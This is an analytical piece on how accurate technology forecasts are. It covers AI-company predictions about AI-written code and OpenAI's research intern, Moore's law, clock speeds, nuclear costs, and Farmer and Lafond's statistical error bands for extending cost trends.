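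Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, checked the forecast that October in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt and judged it only on Anthropic's own code. Amodei had just told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when Benioff pressed him, he narrowed this to many teams, "not uniformly". Greenblatt believed, based partly on conversations with employees, that AI wrote around 90% of the code on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. These estimates covered merged lines, which engineers add to a shared code base. Counting all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, would bring the company-wide figure closer to 90%.

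By January 2026, the claimed percentages were higher. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. An Anthropic spokesperson put the company's figure at 70% to 90%, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). AI wrote a much smaller share of code outside the AI companies.

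| Date of figure | Whose code | Which lines | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Microsoft | the company's code | about 30% |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | merged lines | about 50% |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | anything useful, even if run once | closer to 90% |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | company-wide, official figure | 70–90% |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny | his own | 100% |
| January 2026 | US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site | functions in the Python language | 29% |

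John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, put the twelve-month deadline in his calendar expecting to laugh at it. When the day came, he wrote in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI probably was writing 90% or more of all new lines of code. He attributed this to people using AI to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If people write as many lines as before and AI writes ten times as many, AI's share is 10/11, or 91%, even though it hasn't replaced any human work.

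The share of lines is therefore a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. Greenblatt guessed that even at 90% Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, similarly puts the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year, rising to about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic.

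Amodei's forecast missed even if it referred only to merged code at Anthropic, which seems the fairest charitable reading. Greenblatt expected that version to take 9 to 15 months from the date of the forecast, and the spokesperson's figure at ten months fits that estimate. The midpoint of Amodei's range was four and a half months, so the milestone took two or three times as long as he predicted. If the forecast referred to all professional programmers, it missed by much more.

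Greenblatt also tried to estimate how much the missed prediction should count against Amodei. He read Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. Greenblatt thinks he would have put the chance of failure at a little over twice that. A likelihood ratio of about two is modest evidence against a forecaster, and Greenblatt was more bothered by Amodei's claim that the prediction had come true. He puts more trust in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with each model, because more people check them. The gap between Cherny's figure and the spokesperson's slightly supports Greenblatt's view.

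In January 2026, Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. His wording was similar to the year before, but the claim was much bigger, whereas Musk moved the date and kept roughly the same claim. Anthropic's larger forecast, of powerful AI by early 2027, is also nearly due.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target.

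OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. By that definition, the claim that OpenAI has one is plausible. By mid-August, agents, which are AI systems that work through tasks by themselves, were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor in OpenAI's research organization. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

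In November, OpenAI published a second set of figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covering tasks that agents finished without human help. The March and October figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
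| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the second figure as a 75% failure rate.

OpenAI had met its target by October if "intern" means someone who can do the work with a supervisor stepping in, but not if it means someone who can usually be left alone with a day's work. Agents were finishing about a third of day-long tasks alone, and tasks that take a few days are harder still. Altman could have removed the ambiguity in 2025 by saying what success rate he meant, on which tasks and with how much help. Instead, OpenAI supplied the definition and the measurements later, when it assessed its own progress.

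The rise from March to October is better evidence of progress than the announcement, but an interested speaker measured it and chose to publish it. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the improvement may partly reflect different work. Researchers may have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, which would overstate the improvement, or they may have trusted agents with harder tasks, which would understate it. Outside testing also points to progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested publicly available models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

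The most dramatic series tracks how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated the growth by valuing that use at OpenAI's public prices. The median researcher's use reached $2,400 a day in October. This measures an input to research. Researchers may also have moved to more expensive models, which would raise the total even if they got no more done.

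### Transistor counts and clock speeds

Executives can forecast well when they are extending a measured series. In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, so he had a commercial interest in promoting integrated circuits. He plotted the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, and found that it was doubling every year and had reached about 60. He expected the pace to hold for at least ten more years, which would mean 65,000 components by 1975.

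By 1975 the densest memory chips had come close to that number. Moore, by then at Intel, attributed the growth to larger chips, finer features and layouts that wasted less space. He thought the first two would continue, but there was little wasted space left to remove, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. He could forecast this change because he knew its cause, which is the kind of knowledge an insider can add to a trend. Transistor counts rose from 2,300 in Intel's first processor in 1971 to 57 billion in Apple's M1 Max in 2021, a doubling about every two years. The industry also treated Moore's forecast as a schedule and spent heavily to keep to it, so the forecast was partly responsible for its own success.

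Intel's forecast about clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, began in much the same way. Intel's Pentium chips ran at 60 million cycles a second (60 MHz) in 1993 and 1.5 billion (1.5 GHz) in late 2000, doubling roughly every 20 months. In the early 2000s Intel expected to reach 10 GHz within the decade. At the old pace it would have done so in about 2005, so the forecast was no more ambitious than the trend.

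Intel's Pentium 4 peaked at 3.8 GHz in late 2004, and the company dropped a planned 4 GHz version the same year. In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts.

The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For decades, when engineers shrank a transistor's width and length by a factor of 1.4, its capacitance fell by 1.4, and they could also lower the voltage by 1.4 and raise the clock speed by 1.4. Power per transistor fell by half, and so did the area of each transistor, so the chip ran no hotter. In the early 2000s voltage stopped falling, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With V fixed, the same shrinkage and rise in clock speed leave power per transistor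 unchanged in half the area, so heat per square centimeter doubles with each generation.

In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, one of Intel's senior technologists, warned that if chip design continued on its current path, chips would give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and a rocket nozzle by 2010. Intel's engineers knew about the heat limit, but the company's forecasts assumed they would get around it.

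Transistor counts kept doubling during this period, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. A buyer who heard in 2005 that Intel had missed its clock-speed target might have wrongly concluded that chips had stopped improving. A buyer who had extended the clock-speed trend would have been as wrong as Intel. Both buyers would have mistakenly treated clock speed as the measure of progress in computing.

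### Nuclear construction costs

For decades, the measured trend in US nuclear power moved in a different direction from the forecasts. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold some of the first large reactors at a fixed price and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which suggests that they believed their estimates. After that, the customers, mostly electricity companies, carried the risk.

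The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed 75 nuclear power plants that builders started between 1966 and 1977. On average, they cost about three times the original estimate. The average overrun was 109% for plants started in 1966 and 1967 and 281% for those started in 1974 and 1975. Estimates rose over the period, but actual costs rose faster.

In *The Economics of Nuclear Reactors* (2009), Mark Cooper, an energy analyst and critic of nuclear power, found the same thing happening again. In the early 2000s, promoters of a "nuclear renaissance" published cost projections about a third as high as the costs of reactors completed in the 1990s would suggest. By 2009, the newest projections were over four times as high as the first ones.

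A bias that stays at a factor of three for decades is large, but it can be corrected. In the late 2000s, the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia expected two new reactors to cost about $14 billion. Multiplying by three gives $42 billion. The reactors came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a cost of around $35 billion. The corrected figure was too high, but much closer than the original estimate. A similar correction would not have worked on the dates Musk predicted.

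### Forecasts that were too cautious

Executives sometimes err by being too pessimistic. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that 15 years would be an early estimate for very useful quantum computers, 30 a late one, and that many people would believe 20. Quantum computers exploit the physics of very small systems and could solve some problems that ordinary computers can't practically solve. The next day, shares in several quantum computing companies fell by more than a third.

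That March, Huang invited industry executives on stage at Nvidia's conference and joked that they were there to explain why he had been wrong. Their disagreement with him is weaker evidence than the measurements, since their companies had just lost much of their market value. In December 2024 Google had shown that enlarging its error-correcting blocks of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) cut their error rate by about half at each step, whereas errors had tended to increase as earlier designs grew. In 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that a machine with fewer than a million qubits could break a widely used form of encryption in under a week. In 2019 he and a colleague had estimated 20 million. Existing machines were still very far from a million. Huang's forecast can't formally fail before 2040, but it looks too cautious, and he backed away from it within months.

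Experts can also misjudge progress in their own field. Rémi Coulom wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, and in 2014 he guessed that a computer might need ten more years to beat a top professional without a handicap. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

Predictions by a technology's critics should be scored the same way as those by its promoters, and some critics also have a stake in the outcome. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, which sold phone software, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone taking any significant market share. The iPhone later took roughly a fifth of smartphone sales worldwide and about half of those in the United States.

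The best-known critic of AI is probably Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a widely read newsletter. In March 2024 he titled one issue *Have We Reached Peak AI?* In July he argued that OpenAI could survive only by raising more money than any startup ever had, and continuing to do so. His account of the finances was reasonable, since OpenAI lost about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. But investors provided the money, first $6.6 billion in October 2024 and then a round of up to $40 billion in 2025. The suggestion that AI had peaked in early 2024 has held up poorly. OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months of 2026.

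The claim that AI would stop improving is separate from the claim that the companies selling it would run out of money, and the second could still come true after the first has failed. A prediction of collapse is also hard to score if it has no date. Musk's predictions gave timeframes, so his critics could check them.

Greenblatt did better as a critic of the 90% forecast because he said what he was counting, gave his own range of dates, and conceded that the claim might be true on a broader count.

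### What lists of failed predictions leave out

Popular lists of failed predictions, like the one of Musk's misses, tend to make forecasters look worse than they are. People collect failures because they find them funny or dislike the speaker. Once a prediction comes true, it soon looks obvious, and few people record it.

Suppose an executive makes 100 predictions, of which 60 come true and 40 fail. If someone compiling a list notices half the failures and 5% of the successes, the list will contain 20 failures and 3 successes. A reader will see a failure rate of 87%, but the true rate is 40%.

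In 2014, when Tesla was making about 35,000 cars a year, it planned a battery factory that would let it build 500,000 a year by 2020. In 2016 Musk moved the date up to 2018, and Tesla missed it. Tesla made just under 510,000 cars in 2020, so the original forecast was almost exactly right. The list of 37 predictions about self-driving leaves out this forecast and covers only Musk's worst subject, so it can't show his average accuracy across all subjects.

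Repetition also inflates the count. Three of the 28 misses concern the same coast-to-coast drive across the United States, which Musk promised in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Most of the others repeat the mistaken belief that full autonomy was nearly finished. The record is still damning, but it is closer to one long error than to 28 independent ones.

Scoring predictions only as met or missed also ignores the size of the error. Amodei's 90% prediction and Musk's two-year prediction would both count as missed, though the first was late by some months and the second by eight years.

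Some famous examples of failed predictions are unreliable. No one has found good evidence that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said there was a world market for about five computers. Ken Olsen, the founder of the computer company Digital Equipment, did say in 1977 that nobody would want a computer at home, but by his own account he meant a central computer that would run the house.

Selection can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. People remember Moore's forecast because it held for fifty years, and have mostly forgotten the trend in clock speeds, which looked just as steady in 2000. Lists of predictions rarely include vague ones with no deadline, because nobody can show that they were wrong. The remedy in each case is to choose the set of forecasts before looking at the results, for example by taking every dated forecast that a company made in a given year.

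### Past AI hype and present forecasts

Muehlhauser asked whether past AI hype should lower today's forecasts. The answer depends on the evidence behind those forecasts. Suppose a listener sees a 40% chance of some AI ability by 2030 based on measured trends, then raises it to 50% because several AI executives say it is coming. If she learns that people in the field have a long history of overpromising, she has good reason to return to 40%, but no reason to go lower, because that estimate rests only on the measurements.

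Going below 40% would require hype to be more common when progress is slow. It is at least as plausible that hype is more common when progress is fast, because fast progress excites people and attracts money. However, a company with little to show may have more need to make promises. If AI researchers were optimists by nature, the hype that Muehlhauser found should not have declined after 1973.

The early forecasts were also guesses, made decades ahead, about when machines would match people at everything, and no one at the time had a series to extend. The two AI company forecasts described above covered a year or less and named something that people could at least try to count. One came true but took two or three times as long as predicted. The company that made the other says it met the deadline, but its definition requires less than most people would expect of an intern. Two forecasts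 are too few to establish a pattern, and both concern the forecaster's own industry, where the speaker can see the most. They suggest correcting short-range forecasts of this kind by months, but they give little help with a forecast for 2035.

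## Extending a measured trend and knowing its margin of error

A trend forecast can fail even when nobody exaggerates, as Intel's clock-speed forecast did, so anyone relying on a trend needs to know how far such forecasts usually miss. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for how fast the errors of one simple forecasting method should grow. They then compared it with thousands of hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date using only earlier data.

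### Drift and volatility

The method uses the yearly changes in the natural logarithm of a cost. Suppose a product costs $100, $88, $81, $70, $66 and $59 in six successive years. The five changes are −0.128, −0.083, −0.146, −0.059 and −0.112. Their average, −0.106, is the drift, μ, which means the cost falls by about 10% a year. Their standard deviation, 0.035, is the volatility, K, which measures how much the yearly change varies. The number of changes, m, is 5.

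The analyst forecasts by applying the drift to the latest cost for each year ahead. Over three years, that gives $59 × e^(−0.106 × 3), or about $43.

Farmer and Lafond's method is a random walk with drift, which assumes that price shocks last. If a factory fire raises the price by 5% this year, next year's forecast starts from that higher price. If she had instead fitted a straight line through all six points, she would have assumed that a bad year has no lasting effect. Farmer and Lafond found that their method gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

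Only the first and last costs affect the estimated drift, since the costs in between cancel out. Under this model, the analyst would learn little more about the drift from monthly figures than from yearly ones, so she needs a longer record to estimate it more precisely.

### How the error band widens

If K is the volatility, m the number of past changes and τ the number of years ahead, the variance of the forecast error (on the logarithmic scale) is:

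variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the bracket, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds a new shock with variance K², so the typical error from these shocks is about 3.2 times as large after ten years as after one year (the square root of ten).

The second term, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. The past data are noisy, so the estimate is slightly wrong, and the error adds up every year of the forecast. If the drift is off by two percentage points a year, the forecast is off by about 20% after ten years. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the historical record. In longer forecasts, error in the drift adds more uncertainty than future shocks do.

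The analyst also has to estimate K, and with only a few years of data her estimate may be too low by chance. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond take the band from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which treats large errors as more likely than the normal distribution does. A 95% band extends 2.0 standard deviations either side of the forecast if the record has thirty changes, but 2.8 if it has five.

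The table shows this for a technology with a volatility of 0.15. A factor of 3 means the cost could be three times the forecast or a third of it.

| Years ahead | Bracket, 5-year record | 95% band, 5-year record | Bracket, 30-year record | 95% band, 30-year record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | factor of 1.6 | 1.03 | factor of 1.4 |
| 5 | 10 | factor of 3.7 | 5.8 | factor of 2.1 |
| 10 | 30 | factor of 9.8 | 13.3 | factor of 3.1 |
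| 20 | 100 | factor of 64 | 33.3 | factor of 5.9 |

Ten years ahead, the five-year record gives a band so wide that it is nearly useless, while the thirty-year record still says something.

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Ten years ahead, the central forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.0), or $0.30 in 2013 dollars. The bracket is 10 + 100/33, or 13.0, so the standard deviation is 0.15 × √13.0, or 0.54. Multiplying by 2.04 gives 1.10, a factor of 3 either way, so the 95% band runs from $0.10 to $0.91. The band extends above $0.82, so even a 33-year downward trend didn't rule out a higher price in 2023 than in 2013.

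### Thousands of forecasts from the past

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond used the 53 of their 66 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. From every possible starting year for each technology, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five changes and forecast every later year in the record. Five changes is a very short record, but it left the most years to test. This gave 8,212 possible hindcasts, of which the main analysis used the 6,391 that reached no more than 20 years ahead.

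The errors grew with the forecast horizon at the rate the formula predicted. They shrank as the researchers raised m, the length of the record, from 4 to 16. This is some evidence that rates of improvement are fairly stable, since old data would have made the forecasts worse if the rates kept changing. Beyond about eleven years, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though there are few data at those horizons.

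The number of hindcasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A series covering T years gives (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 hindcasts, so the 79-year record for American milk supplies 2,701, about a third of the total. Many hindcasts also overlap; for example, forecasts made in 1960 and 1961 share most of their data. Farmer and Lafond found similar results when they gave each technology equal weight or dropped a random half of the technologies.

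The choice of technologies is a more serious problem. A hindcast from 1975 should use no information from after 1975, but Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving. They left out 13 technologies, a fifth of the collection, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. The hindcasts therefore show how well the method works on technologies that did improve overall, and a forecaster with a promising new series can't know whether it will be one of them. Some of the 13, however, such as corn and crude oil, were commodities that few people would have expected to get steadily cheaper.

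About three-quarters of the 53 series cover chemicals and metals. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which would have been a hard test of any trend in plastics prices.

### Shocks that carry over

Squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as the simple formula predicted, because an unexpected change in one year tends to continue into the next. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by making each year's change the sum of the drift, a new shock, and a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. If θ is 0.63 and a shortage unexpectedly raises costs by 10% this year, it adds about another 6% next year. Some of this carryover may be an artifact, because yearly figures are usually averages over twelve months, and averaging can spread a single shock over two years.

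For long records and long horizons, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) simplifies the correction to multiplying the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ at 0.63, the factor is 1.9, which makes the band 38% wider on the logarithmic scale.

For solar, the full correction widens the ten-year band from a factor of 3 to a factor of about 4. It also raises the chance that modules in 2030 will cost at least as much as in 2013 from under 2% to about 5%, the figure Farmer and Lafond published.

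The right value of θ is uncertain. Most of the series are too short to estimate θ reliably for each technology, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all of them. The individual estimates averaged about 0.25, which was too small to explain the errors. They chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the real ones, so they partly tuned the band to the data they tested it on. Still, this single value fitted twenty different horizons, which is impressive. In the follow-up study, Lafond and colleagues used values of about 0.2, which would widen the band by less than 20% compared with θ = 0.

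### Wright's law

Time itself doesn't lower costs, so a forecaster might do better with a measure closer to the cause, such as cumulative production. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, observed that the cost of an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. This is known as Wright's law, or the experience curve. Lafond and colleagues estimated that solar modules got about 23% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production.

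"How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?" tested Wright's law on 51 technologies, using the same hindcasting method and nearly the same data as Farmer and Lafond. The test gave Wright's law a large advantage by using the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Its forecasts were still only slightly better than those made by extending the trend in time, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

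The two methods agree because production usually grows at a fairly steady rate. Cumulative production grows even more steadily, since one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. In Lafond and colleagues' data, cumulative solar production grew by about 37% a year, doubling every 2.2 years. A 23% fall every 2.2 years equals a fall of about 11% a year, so the two forecasts were almost identical.

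Forecasts based on time and forecasts based on cumulative production would diverge if production suddenly sped up or slowed down. A government deciding whether to subsidize a technology needs the second kind, known as Wright's law, because a trend over time can't show how extra production would affect costs. But Wright's law can guide that decision only if production causes costs to fall. Lower prices also raise demand, and therefore production, and Lafond and colleagues stress that the data have not established which causes which.

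Forecasters can also get very different rates from the same approach. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), estimated how much the cost of building a whole solar plant falls with each doubling of capacity. The figure was 34% worldwide, 15% in Brazil and 49% in Europe. Europe's rate was probably higher because its capacity doubled fewer times while production elsewhere made the modules it bought cheaper, not because Europeans learned three times as fast as Brazilians.

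A cost forecast for a new technology can depend on which production is counted. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, studied electrolyzers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The older alkaline type has about 24 gigawatts installed, and the newer PEM type has very little. If both types share one experience curve, PEM starts from the 24 gigawatts, so each doubling takes a lot of production and PEM stays more expensive than Western alkaline machines throughout the projection. If each type's costs fall only with its own production, PEM doubles quickly from a small base and eventually becomes the cheaper type. Atouife and Jenkins consider both assumptions defensible and recommend running several versions of the projection.

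### The 2013 solar forecast, twelve years on

Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast can now be scored. For 2025, the central forecast was $0.25 per watt in 2013 dollars. US prices rose by roughly 36% in between, so this is about $0.34 in 2025 dollars. These are the bands for 2025, including the correction for shocks that carry over:

| Probability that the price is in the band | Band for 2025, in 2025 dollars per watt |
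|---|---|
| 50% | $0.19 to $0.58 |
| 80% | $0.12 to $0.96 |
| 95% | $0.07 to $1.67 |

Dardour and colleagues report that in Europe in 2025, bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides and made up 68% of the market, cost $0.27, and high-efficiency modules cost $0.15. Both prices are below the central forecast but inside the 80% band, so they are consistent with the forecast. The cheapest category had fallen to $0.07 by early 2026, just inside the 95% band for that year.

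The extended trend slightly underestimated how fast prices would fall. They fell by 11% to 15% a year, depending on the type of module, compared with the roughly 10% that Farmer and Lafond had assumed. According to Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *Clean technology cost projections*, recent studies have found that many published cost projections are also too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

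The comparison isn't exact, because the forecast used average selling prices from consulting firms and the 2025 figures are European benchmarks. Long series often have this problem. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price*, a widely used chart of prices since 1975, combines three sources and uses Farmer and Lafond's figures only for 2004 to 2009.

Prices in 2025 may also overstate how far costs have fallen, because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and often sold modules near or below cost. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* describes prices as relatively stable between 2025 and early 2026, after a dramatic drop since 2022.

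One successful forecast with such a wide band is modest evidence for the method, because the 95% band also includes $1.12, what the price would have been in 2025 dollars if it hadn't fallen at all since 2013.

### Telling a trend break from a bad year

Suppose an analyst expects solar module prices to fall 10% over the next year, but they rise 10% instead. With a volatility of 0.15, that result is only about 1.3 standard deviations from her forecast. A price at least that high would occur about one time in ten even if the trend hadn't changed, so the rise alone is weak evidence of a trend break.

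Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. A 10% rise is about 1.9 times as probable if prices have stopped falling as it is if the old trend continues. An analyst who had put the chance of a stop at 5% should now put it at about 9%. A year of unchanged prices would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, and it would take ten such years in a row to reach a combined ratio of 9.

The length of the wait depends on how steady the trend was. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and volatility. The last column shows how long a typical price would take to leave the 95% band if improvement stopped completely, assuming that shocks don't carry over.

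| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Years to leave the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 3 |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −0.04 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 12 |
| Primary aluminum | −0.02 | 0.08 | never |

As a rough rule, the wait before a stop in a trend becomes detectable is four times the square of the ratio of volatility to drift. Milk gets cheaper very slowly, but so regularly that a stop would show up sooner than for solar modules. For solar, the wait rises to about thirty years if shocks carry over from one year to the next (θ = 0.63). A slowdown is harder to detect than a stop. If solar's rate of improvement halved, the typical price would never leave the 95% band, because even 33 years of data establish the old rate only to within about five percentage points a year.

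Statistics alone are therefore slow to detect all but the most obvious breaks in a trend, and solar's history shows how easily an observer can mistake a temporary shortage for a break. In the mid-2000s, a shortage of purified silicon, the main raw material, stopped module prices from falling for several years, after which they dropped steeply. In 2021 and 2022, another shortage pushed silicon prices to more than three times their 2020 level, but by 2024 they had fallen to half the 2020 level.

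An analyst who searches thirty years of data for the most suspicious date will usually find an apparent break in the trend, even in pure noise. A better method is to choose the date for an outside reason, such as a change in how companies make the product, and then check whether the rate differs before and after it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, tested four measures of AI capability for a change in rate. Three sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For the fourth, a single straight line fitted best, but it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the test was unlikely to detect a change in rate even if one occurred.

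Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each produced more progress than another century on the old trend would have. AI Impacts (2015), the project that ran the study, warns that the researchers picked trends in which they already suspected large jumps, so the rate of interruptions this implies is at best a loose upper bound. These events were also sudden jumps in level, after which a trend can continue at its old rate.

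When a break in a trend has a known cause, that cause is often better evidence than the trend. Intel's engineers knew about the heat limit three years before clock speeds stopped rising, but the limit wasn't visible in the clock-speed data.

### Whether every exponential ends

Growth in a finite world eventually meets a limit, so every exponential trend flattens into an S-curve. Critics often raise this as an objection to trend forecasts, but it doesn't show when a trend will flatten. They could have raised it about solar prices in any year since the 1970s.

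The early part of an S-curve also looks almost exactly like an exponential. The standard S-curve, the logistic, falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of its ceiling it is 10% below, which is well within the yearly noise of most technologies, and at half its ceiling it is 50% below. Early data are therefore of very little use for estimating the ceiling.

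Predicting that a trend is about to bend is also risky. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the example of a preprint by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The length of task AI systems can complete had been growing exponentially, and the preprint argued that this growth was on an S-curve close to leveling off. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. The foundation calls this a debunking, which goes a little far. The new results are evidence against an imminent bend, but they can't rule out a later one.

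As a rule of thumb, the essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests expecting a trend that nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. The rule assumes that the present is probably an ordinary moment in the trend's life, not very near its start or end. On that assumption, a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t + y) chance of lasting at least y more. A 33-year trend has a 77% chance of lasting another decade, and a five-year trend has a 33% chance. The assumption is shaky when the forecaster noticed the trend only because it had just become spectacular, and any real knowledge of the cause should take precedence over it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly recommends starting from the recent trend and then investigating what is driving it.

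Farmer and Lafond's band allows for ordinary fluctuations and for error in the estimated rate. Because they fitted its width to real hindcasts, it also partly allows for breaks, if these are about as frequent and large as in the 53 series. It doesn't allow for a technology that stops improving, because they left out series without a clear improvement. It also can't reflect a limit that engineers already know about.

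Fuel limits how far the cost of electricity from coal can fall. Farmer and Lafond point out that fuel accounts for about 40% of that cost and has no downward price trend. Even if all other costs fell to zero, the electricity could get only about 60% cheaper unless the plants burned less coal for each kilowatt-hour. A forecaster who extended a falling trend in total cost past that point would be predicting something nearly impossible, even if the error band were narrow.

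Farmer and Lafond also extended the trend in solar energy production and noted that, if it continued, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They gave no error band for this projection and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In 2024 solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is roughly a fifth of the energy people use.

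## Experts and trend models tested on the same outcomes

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared specialists' forecasts with those of trend models for the same costs on the same date, across six energy technologies. The trend models were more accurate, even though they leave out much of what specialists know.

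### How the comparison worked

The specialists' forecasts came from expert elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask for probabilities as well as best guesses. For example, researchers might ask a solar engineer for the median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile of solar costs in 2030. The engineer judges the true cost equally likely to be above or below the median, with a 10% chance of being below the 10th percentile and a 10% chance of being above the 90th.

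Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, describe a clarity test for forecasting questions, which requires that everyone be able to agree on the answer once the date arrives. Altman's target of an intern-level research assistant would have failed this test. Verdolini and colleagues also point out that experts, unlike trend models, needn't assume that the past rate of change will continue. The cost of Brazilian sugarcane ethanol, for example, fell much faster after 1985 than before, so a trend forecast made that year would have been too pessimistic.

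Meng and colleagues compared the experts' forecasts with those of four trend models, some of which extrapolated costs over time and others over cumulative production. They made the model forecasts as if in various past years, looking at most ten years ahead, and checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019.

The researchers first checked how often the actual cost fell between the forecasts' 5th and 95th percentiles, which should happen nine times in ten. It happened much more often for the models than for the experts. A forecaster can do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the researchers also checked how close the medians came to the actual costs. The models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a climate research center involved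 in the study.

Six technologies is a small sample. If experts and models were equally good, the models would still come closer on at least five of the six about 11% of the time. The technologies also depend on many of the same policies, so the six results aren't independent. Some of the experts' ranges contained the 2019 cost. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that models are better in general. Two of the four, Laura Diaz Anadon and Elena Verdolini, have spent years working with expert surveys, so they had little reason to want this result.

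The test may have been slightly unfair to the experts. Energy surveys of this kind have asked about dates from 2020 to 2050, so the researchers probably had to infer what most experts would have said about 2019. A more basic limit is that the comparison could include only technologies with a cost record, because trend models need one. It can't show how well experts forecast technologies too new to have a record, which is when forecasters need experts most.

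### Forecasts that were too high

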